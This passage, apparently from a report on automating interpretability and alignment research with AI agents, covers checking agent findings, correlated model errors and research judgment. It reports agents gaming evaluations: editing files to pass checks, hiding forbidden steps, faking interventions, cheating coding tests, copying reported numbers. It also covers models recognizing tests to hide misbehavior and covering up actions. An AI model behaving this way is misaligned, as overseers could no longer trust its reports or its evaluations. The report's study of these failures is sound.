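A vague description with A = 1 and B = 0.2 scores 0.33, although the ordinary average would be 0.6. For the output score, the agent changes the feature's activation and records which tokens become more or less likely. The description gains credit for covering tokens that become more likely and loses credit for covering those that become less likely. A language model then rates the explanation of the connection from 1 to 5.

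On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% for input, compared with 78.3% for Han and colleagues' agent. It scored 66.7% for output, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that doesn't refine its descriptions. These comparisons favor DAFI because only DAFI revised its descriptions using the same scores. Better evidence for the scoring rule comes from two researchers who rated 40 explanations without seeing the scores. Their ratings correlated with the score for the connection at 0.81 and 0.78.

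Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. Detection and fuzzing test only the input, so they miss part of what most of these features do. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a steering tool but little reason to use it, while DAFI can't pass without studying the effects of an intervention.

Agents can thus take over the reading of results to the extent that the scoring rule captures what researchers mean by understanding. Writing the rule still takes judgment. Liu and colleagues had to decide that a description should exclude near misses as reliably as it covers positive cases, that 80% is enough for each, and that a feature's explanation should include its effect on the output.

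## Who checks the findings when agents produce most of them?

Agents can now run interpretability experiments faster than people can check them. In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) said that general coding agents already do such research when asked, and that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He concluded that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate part of the checking. Based on its work with Scribe, Goodfire similarly called human verification the main bottleneck to scaling up agents' experiments.

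Goodfire considers this backlog less harmful than the one in software. When agents write a large program that nobody has reviewed, people can find it hard to change without the agents' help. An unreviewed experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on related questions. But the research backlog is less harmful only while nobody builds on the unreviewed results. An interpretability researcher, commenting on *Human-guided agentic research*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, reports that agents quickly turn single findings into general rules. The researcher adds that one plausible but wrong rule can spoil all the work that follows.

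These are practitioners' impressions. None of them compared what an extra hour of review adds with what an extra hour of agent time adds, which would be needed to show that review is the bottleneck. The evidence is better on how well people and software can check an agent's findings, and on which errors they miss.

### Comparing agents with published answers

An obvious way to check an agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published circuit analyses. The tasks included completing names (in two models), completing acronyms, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

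The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, received the location of every component and 20 example prompts. It could patch activations, inspect attention and write new prompts. In each round it listed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. After it described each component, Claude grouped the components by function. GPT-5 then judged the results by matching each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper.

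The agent made 6,382 tool calls across all runs. It did no better than the same model did when given the results of standard experiments on ten prompts and asked for a one-shot explanation. Both systems often came close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently.

At face value, the agent's experiments added nothing. However, Haklay and colleagues found three problems with the comparison itself.

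The published answer used to score an agent may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the team tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A scoring rule that accepts only the published label would penalize an agent for a more accurate description.

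The scoring also ignores how a system reached its explanation. To test a head in the name-completion circuit, the agent wrote sentences with different verbs, sentences in which both people act, and one about a company and a client instead of two people. The one-shot system couldn't run any tests, but it gets the same credit if it gives the same description.

Finally, the model may already know the answer, as Claude did for the name-completion circuit. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling it. Claude's recall was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. Few circuits have been studied well, so an informed guess has a good chance of being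 right.

Memorization is a problem for replication tests in general. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, describes agents that report numbers that did not come from any run, sometimes copying them from the paper they were supposed to reproduce.

To find out whether Claude used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues shuffled the results of each tool and mixed them with the real ones:

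noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α runs from 0, where the system gets only real data, to 1, where it gets only shuffled data. On the name-completion task, both systems' scores hardly changed at lower noise levels but dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone can't explain this drop, but a model that has memorized the published roles could use the data just to recognize which role fits a given head, and it would also fail once the data became unreadable. The stable scores at lower noise are ambiguous too, since the original pattern may still have been visible.

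A cleaner solution is to test agents on circuits that no model can have read about, as AgenticInterpBench does. On that benchmark, testing hypotheses improved the results, though only slightly for some models.

### Checking a grouping without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies. The team swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

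A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when a head is closer to its own group than to any other. The table shows averages over all heads for the five tasks on which the team reports this check.

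| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

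Both systems beat random grouping on every task but usually did worse than the experts. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones, which is some evidence that the score reflects the quality of a grouping. A laboratory could use the score to choose among repeated runs without asking an expert.

The check can show that three heads belong together, but not whether an agent has described their function correctly. The published groups also score low in absolute terms, with only 0.02 for colored objects. Either that grouping is loose or the measure misses something, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

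### Agents that rerun the research

Another approach is to have a second agent rerun the first one's work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built such a checker, MechEvalAgent, in a project that Tan co-wrote. It asks three things about a piece of interpretability research:

- Coherence: do the plan, code, results and conclusions agree with one another?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh session that hasn't seen the report get the same results?
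- Generalizability: does the finding hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

The team tried it on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating known findings and half investigating open questions such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. People had written the other ten. Human experts reviewed the same projects with the same checklists.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many of the reproducibility failures were minor, such as a shape error that the research agent fixed in the next block of code. Others undermined the projects' conclusions. In one replication of the name-completion study, the report said the evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. In a project on unanswerable questions, disabling the supposedly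 important circuit had 73% as much effect as disabling random components.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures they had identified and reported another 51 that they had not. Agreement was weaker on failures alone, because the agent and the experts both flagged only 67 of the 138 that either reported.

Some of the 51 extra failures may be due to the method. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, whereas one expert reviewed each project once. The agent therefore had more chances to notice problems and to raise false alarms. The experts rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of its complaints were fair, but all three experts co-wrote the paper.

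The strongest result is that running the code matters. When the team removed MechEvalAgent's access to the code, or let it read but not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. For example, a reader couldn't have known from the report alone that one agent had computed its main metric on only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent usually checked an agent-written project in under 30 minutes, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours.

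The experts still caught things MechEvalAgent missed. For example, in a study of multilingual instructions, a report gave a neuron a support value of +0.13 across the full task, but the number came from translation alone. MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was meant to detect. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, which its instructions forbade, and played down negative evidence when the rules were unclear. It also sometimes changed code it should have copied exactly. Stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly solved these problems, but the team had to notice them first. Chenhao Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

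A checker can rerun an agent's experiment only if the materials exist. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories generated by automated research agents and found that 92 lacked the evidence needed for reliable verification. In 79 of these, a dataset or trained model was unavailable. These weren't interpretability projects, but interpretability would need the same remedy, which is to require agents to save everything a checker needs.

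### How correct results can lead to false confidence

Checking each project separately may not be enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that a large body of agent research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, and its argument covers all research on AI alignment, including interpretability. It runs as follows:

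1. Before deploying a new model, developers need a realistic estimate of the probability that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. They can't safely measure this by letting the model act where it could do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and measurements of activations.
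3. Deciding what this evidence implies is a task without clear criteria, and human judgment on it is systematically flawed. Training agents on human approval therefore rewards work that looks right, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
4. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model being tested.
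5. Agents' errors are correlated, because the agents share weights, training data and methods. Anyone who treats their results as independent will be too confident, even if each result is correct within its stated uncertainty.
6. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. In this case, developers might deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. For illustration, if each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all mislead if it is false, that chance is at least 10%, and adding more papers that rely on the same assumption wouldn't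 lower that minimum.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mostly conceptual. Their main evidence about current models is that the models misbehave on hard tasks. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding problems 45% of the time. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that errors will become harder to detect, which is plausible but difficult to test because researchers can't count the errors they have missed.

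One objection is that people will trust agents less. A commenter on the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expects researchers to know that some of the work is bad without knowing which parts. They would then learn no more from millions of agent-written papers than from thousands of human ones. If so, the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence, and better checking would let researchers use the good work. But general distrust doesn't show which papers share an assumption, so it prevents overconfidence only if people happen to discount the evidence enough.

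### A second opinion from a different model

If agents make the same errors because they share weights and training, a natural remedy is to have a different model check their work. Wang and colleagues already do this in Mechanist, where GPT-5.4 reviews the work of agents running on Claude Opus 4.7.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much a second model helps in a simple setting, where two models judge whether fixed claims are true. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a false claim at the rate

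false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces the share to 4.2%.

The study's measurements, which covered 15 models from five families, fit this pattern. Many of the models' verdicts were read from their activations with simple classifiers called probes. For one type of probe, choosing the two models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reading activations instead of written answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but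 only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

More reviewers don't help much either if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found an average error correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

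k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Better models may therefore be better reviewers individually, but combining them may help less.

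These studies asked models for verdicts on fixed questions. A reviewer that reruns an experiment on new data can discover its mistake, even if it started with the same false belief as the original researcher. Gathering new evidence therefore probably makes a review more independent than using a new model does.

### Breaking the work into checkable parts

People may also be able to divide a difficult judgment into parts that are easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues and avoid the problem by choosing tasks that existing benchmarks can score. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, developed training methods to address ten problems such as deception and flattery. The agents produced far more methods than people could rerun, so the team added safeguards. Each agent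 had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, and nobody could change the paper afterward. A monitor compared the paper with the code, and a separate benchmark that the agents never saw tested whether the improvement was real.

The best methods worked on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The team detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others had concealed a forbidden step. The true rate may be higher, since this figure counts only detected cheating and the monitor that approved the code ran on the same model as the agents.

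This is good evidence that people don't have to judge every result when a task has a reliable measure. But people still had to choose the benchmarks, and when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that dividing the task into parts will work as well for an overall safety judgment. Some parts would still need judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model. Someone would also have to combine the answers, and no existing method does this satisfactorily when the answers' uncertainties are correlated.

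### Do interventions solve the problem?

Interpretability seems better placed than most safety research to avoid this problem. Chenhao Tan calls it a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some compute, and because researchers can test many claims by intervention. Another note from the UK AI Security Institute, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests a useful criterion, which is whether researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and adjust. Disabling an attention head in GPT-2 easily meets this criterion. If an agent says that a head copies names and the model still copies names without it, the explanation needs revision, even if the agent and its reviewer both believed it.

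Agents don't always use this advantage. Claude Code, for example, often skipped causal interventions when nobody required them. Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have disabled components when their code hadn't, and one whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list. A checker that reads and runs the code can catch these failures fairly easily.

A properly run intervention can still support a wrong explanation. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that observing what changed after an intervention doesn't establish why it changed. It cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who patched the direction in a model's activations that seemed to carry a feature and saw the expected change in behavior. Patching a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change, so the original result didn't show that the model was using the feature. An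 intervention can also make an important component look irrelevant, as the backup heads in the name-completion circuit show.

Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions that link an intervention to a causal claim. None of the ten papers they examined had a section for this, and eight treated a good test score, at least in part, as if it were enough to establish the causal claim. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the practice is. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but the reviewers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one.

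*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many incompatible explanations can fit the same behavior. Explanations that fit the existing data equally well may predict different results on new inputs, so more experiments can often distinguish them if someone has thought of the alternative.

Human researchers have these problems too, but agents could repeat them on a much larger scale. If a thousand agents use the same patching code and the same assumption about what a patch shows, a thousand successful tests may provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues describe this correlation, which rerunning the code doesn't remove but changing the method can. It therefore helps that Mechanist repeats supported findings with other methods, datasets or models.

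The argument therefore doesn't apply to narrow claims about what a component does, as long as the tests don't all depend on one assumption, but it still applies to the conclusions that matter most for safety. Researchers can test the claim that a head copies names by disabling the head and checking for the predicted effect. No single intervention can confirm that a model has no hidden goal, because that claim is about everything the researchers failed to find. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may identify one mechanism behind a behavior while missing others, and that an intervention that works on one model may not work on another. Researchers have to judge how far the evidence extends without a clear criterion.

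Researchers could at least measure how often their checks fail. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with agents' help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count how many the second team misses. The exercise could also test a checker such as MechEvalAgent. A good result would be weaker evidence that the checks catch kinds of errors nobody has thought of yet.

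## Can agents judge which questions are worth studying?

A finding can pass every check and still be of little use because it answers a poor question. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both recently changed their minds about which questions are worth studying. Both had aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking them into understandable components and explaining how these produce the network's behavior. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned to more immediate safety problems, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026.

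### Why two teams changed direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the Google DeepMind team was disappointed with progress on full reverse-engineering, both its own and others'. SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and networks often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes the results hard to interpret. Most techniques also struggle with the behavior that now matters most, that of large models that use tools and reason at length. Newer models had also given the team better problems to study, because some of these models cheat, deceive or recognize when someone is testing them.

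In one of their examples, a project at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers used steering to weaken this recognition, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. The steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, even though the field had put a lot of effort into them.

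The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from only a few features. It now believes that using this measure slowed it down considerably. Reducing the reconstruction error didn't help the researchers find out what SAEs were good for, and they learned far more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

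Faster execution would not have corrected this mistake. With today's agents, the team could have trained many more SAEs in 2024 and measured the reconstruction error of each, but it still wouldn't have known how to interpret the results. A poor choice of question can also cancel out the gains from working faster. Suppose a team works three times as fast, but on questions worth a fifth as much. It would achieve 60% of what it would have achieved at its old speed on the better questions.

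Anthropic's team gives more weight to urgency. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think and generalize. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but this may stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

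Other researchers dispute whether such changes are wise. A commenter on the forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that focusing on foreseeable benefits steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues want reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several. When experts disagree about a choice like this, it is hard to say which answer would show that an agent has good judgment.

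### Do models prefer the same proposals as experts?

One possible standard is agreement with experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton used this standard for a benchmark that appeared in August 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. One proposal was to test whether a model trying to evade a monitoring system could exploit what it observes while running, such as delays in the system's responses.

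Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

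To estimate how well a human expert would do, the team compared one researcher's preferences among the proposals with scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first. The scores matched the first researcher's preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched those preferences 60% of the time, and the other 18 did no better than chance.

Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of judgment. Flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so one model out of 19 could easily reach 60% by luck. But when Fable 5 was allowed to reason for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test in which it scored one proposal at a time. Luck alone is less likely to produce both improvements.

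Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the prompt that inspired it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a prompt, though there were only 18 such pairs. Examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like.

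The experts' preferences are also a noisy standard. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

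Before any discussion or filtering, the experts agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterward was 49%. Only the strongly confident judgments made after discussion matched clearly more often than chance, and they supplied 65 of the 353 comparisons. Restricting the benchmark to large differences in score raised agreement further. The 77% therefore describes the minority of cases in which an expert saw a clear winner, and on most comparisons the experts had no shared opinion for a model to match.

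This makes the models' low scores harder to interpret. A model's choices may differ from the experts' because its judgment is poor, or because it judges differently on questions where the experts could be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there are no results to show which explanation is right. But most models could not match the experts' preferences even though the benchmark uses the cases where experts were most likely to be right. A laboratory would therefore have little reason to let these models choose its projects on their own.

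### Choosing methods for a defined task

When someone has already defined a task and a way to score it, an agent's results can serve as the standard instead of expert opinion. The agent can also learn from each result, so a bad first guess uses some compute but needn't spoil the final outcome. In *TASTE*, by contrast, a model has to judge whether a project is worth starting before anyone has run an experiment.

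In the study of name completion in GPT-2 small, an agent could have used the result of each patch to decide which heads to patch next, but no result could have shown whether name completion was worth studying. Agents could be good at choosing the next experiment but poor at judging which questions are worth studying, much as they handle bounded hypotheses better than open ones.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the agents that developed training methods for ten problems such as deception, had a defined task of this kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared them with human experts. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

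closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the original model scores 0.6 on a benchmark, the trained model scores 0.8 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

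Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The team then implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both improved every benchmark and preserved the model's general abilities. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, at about $4 per agent per hour in language model fees. A full run therefore cost about $960 plus the GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

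The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed and couldn't revise it. The agents saw the score of every attempt, and the result for each problem is the best of roughly 150 methods, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. The comparison therefore shows that a large search guided by scores can beat an expert's first idea, but not that an agent's first idea is better than an expert's.

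A second experiment tested more directly whether the agents needed human guidance. In 30 runs, the agents had to start from one of the human ideas, which they could drop after giving it a fair try. In another 30, they chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

Chen and colleagues point out that all the agents began by reading the same survey of published research, so even those without a human starting point were building on human work. The experiment tested only whether a person or an agent should choose among the available approaches, not whether human ideas are useful.

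The agents mostly stayed close to that published work. The team sorted their methods into families of common techniques, and the variety of families declined slightly during the search while scores kept rising. For two problems, a language model also rated the novelty of the winning methods. The agents' methods received 39 and 42, and the human ideas 36 and 41, so the human ideas relied on known techniques too. When the team made agents discard any idea that wasn't novel enough, the ratings rose to 64 and 66. For these problems, picking and combining known techniques well seems to have been enough, and agents could do this without help.

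People had already made the decisions that *TASTE* is meant to measure. They picked the ten problems, chose benchmarks for each and checked that the benchmarks were valid. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping this division of labor, in which people set the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine the best ones.

### Will judgment hold up the rest of the work?

David Africa and Jan Leike disagree about how much this remaining human role will slow research. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that turning a vague concern into a precise question researchers can answer, which he calls formalization, is harder than execution, and that execution was never the main bottleneck. In March 2026, Africa divided alignment research into four kinds of work and made a forecast for each.

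| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Training an SAE on a given layer with given settings | Agents do nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within a field | Working out what a feature or circuit represents | On recent trends, people can delegate much of the experimental work by mid-2027 |
| Formalization | Deciding whether a model's "persona" is a cluster of activations or something else | AI help might double the speed, but no larger change within 18 months |
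| Strategic judgment | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to go |

The forecast is based on what makes a task easy to automate. Agents improve fastest when the task is well specified, someone can easily check the output, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, and the work doesn't draw on many fields. Formalization and strategic judgment meet few of these conditions. For example, a language model can suggest 20 ways to define deception, but someone must recognize which one captures the danger. As execution becomes easier, Africa expects researchers with good judgment to become more valuable, and recommends that funders stop paying primarily for people who implement experiments.

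Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is less worried. In *Alignment is not solved*, which discusses Claude models up to Opus 4.5, he writes that decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his colleagues' research time. If agents did all the engineering, people could get much more done even if they still made these decisions themselves. If taste did become the bottleneck, he suggests, developers could train models on examples of good taste, or let agents try many things, most of them uninteresting, and filter the findings afterward. Agents could then repeat the most interesting experiments many times to check the results.

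Judgment can be a bottleneck even though it takes a small share of researchers' time. Google DeepMind's team may have needed only a few meetings to choose reconstruction error as its measure, but the choice affected much of a year's work. An extra week of careful thought about that choice in early 2024 could well have helped more than several extra engineers.

Leike's proposal to try many things and filter the results is stronger. Chen and colleagues' study shows that it can work. Their agents tried about 150 methods per problem, and benchmark scores showed which ones were good, so nobody had to know in advance which would succeed.

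This approach depends on the filter's accuracy, though. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 findings are important and that a filter judges each finding correctly 77% of the time. It keeps about 8 of the important findings but also about 228 of the others, so only 3% of what it keeps is important. At 60% accuracy, the share falls to 1.5%, and at 99% it rises to 50%. The 77% and 60% accuracies are those of the experts and Fable 5 in *TASTE*, which tested judgments of proposals. A finished result gives a reader more information than a proposal does, so those accuracies may not carry over. Still, the example shows how a noisy filter can leave people searching through hundreds of findings for a few important ones. Asking several models helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Repeating an experiment can't settle whether a result is important, because it only tests whether the result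 is reliable.

Another difficulty, raised in a reader's reply to *Alignment is not solved*, is that people can't keep the judgment for themselves and leave the rest to agents, because the rest also involves judgment. An agent writing analysis code has to decide what to plot and which patterns look interesting enough to report, and people can't review all these small decisions. If the agent leaves out a plot that would have revealed something important, filtering the agent's output later won't recover it.

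Leike could answer that researchers can make much of their work measurable. He lists several areas of alignment research where this has happened, including the automated audits that test models for misbehavior. Similarly, Google DeepMind's team now recommends that interpretability projects have a "proxy task", a task with an objective result that tracks progress toward a larger goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. A laboratory that works this way gives agents something to optimize.

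Someone still has to choose a good proxy task. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem in their work on Sonnet 4.5. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but some of them left its behavior on the test unchanged. An agent told to minimize such mentions could have stopped at any of these directions. The researchers kept looking because they suspected that the model could recognize the test without mentioning it.

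That project also began without any measure of success. One researcher wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use. In another project with Lindsey, a team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The team eventually found a single direction in the activations that seems to represent the character, and only then devised practical tests for it. Nanda and colleagues think this way of working suits people with excellent taste and early access to new models. They recommend stricter limits for most others, such as dropping a line of research that shows no promise within about two weeks.

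The SAE episode supports both sides. The test that changed the Google DeepMind team's mind had a measurable outcome, namely whether classifiers built on SAE features work better on unfamiliar data. A group of agents told to find any practical use for SAEs might have run it within days, which supports Leike. But agents told to reduce reconstruction error would have done that instead, perhaps for months. The decisive step was to replace reconstruction error as the measure, which is the kind of work Africa expects people to keep doing.

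### What the evidence favors so far

Africa's and Leike's predictions differ most for research that nobody has yet made measurable. Africa predicts that in September 2027 people will still have to formalize the questions and set the direction, and that this will limit progress. Leike predicts that laboratories can compensate for agents' weak taste by producing and filtering more results, so progress should continue even if taste doesn't improve.

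The evidence on defined tasks favors Leike. The automated alignment researchers show that agents can choose methods well when they can measure how well they are doing. This is consistent with Africa's forecast, in which agents take over such work first. The results for *TASTE* fit Africa's view of strategic judgment, but half of the 18 months remains, and the standard is noisy. There is hardly any evidence on formalization. Africa calls the existing measurements "thin" and knows of no good benchmark. *TASTE* doesn't fill this gap, because every proposal in it already contains a research question.

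Anthropic's workforce offers some indirect evidence. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that staff use interactively worked six times as many hours as employees did. Human attention has become the bottleneck for the agents' output. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and implementation.

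This is what Africa predicted, although it covers the whole company and not just its researchers. One would also expect it if agents had good judgment that managers did not yet trust. A better test would have people and agents each choose a set of research questions, give both sets the same resources, and ask reviewers who don't know who chose which question to compare the findings a year later.

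Such a test would take a lot of compute, which suggests a limit on Leike's approach too. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods because each one took about half an hour of training on a single GPU. If one experiment occupies a large cluster for weeks, a laboratory can run only a few and has to choose carefully which ones to run before it sees any results.

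## Which interpretability work is limited by compute?

Many interpretability experiments need so little compute that a larger budget wouldn't change which ones researchers run. Others, such as training SAEs for every layer of a large model, need a cluster of GPUs. When agents do the work, running the agents' language model can cost more than the experiments themselves.

### Patching and a cheaper approximation

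Patching every head of GPT-2 small at 15 positions in 100 sentence pairs takes 216,000 runs, or forward passes, but little compute. Each run takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so the whole search takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for a modern GPU, that is two seconds of work. Real code may take several minutes because short runs don't keep a GPU busy, but even then a second GPU would hardly speed up the project.

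The compute required grows quickly with model size and text length. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that AuditBench uses, has 5,120 attention heads. Patching each head at every position in 100 pairs of 1,000-token prompts would take 512 million forward passes, each using almost 40,000 times as much compute as one in the GPT-2 search.

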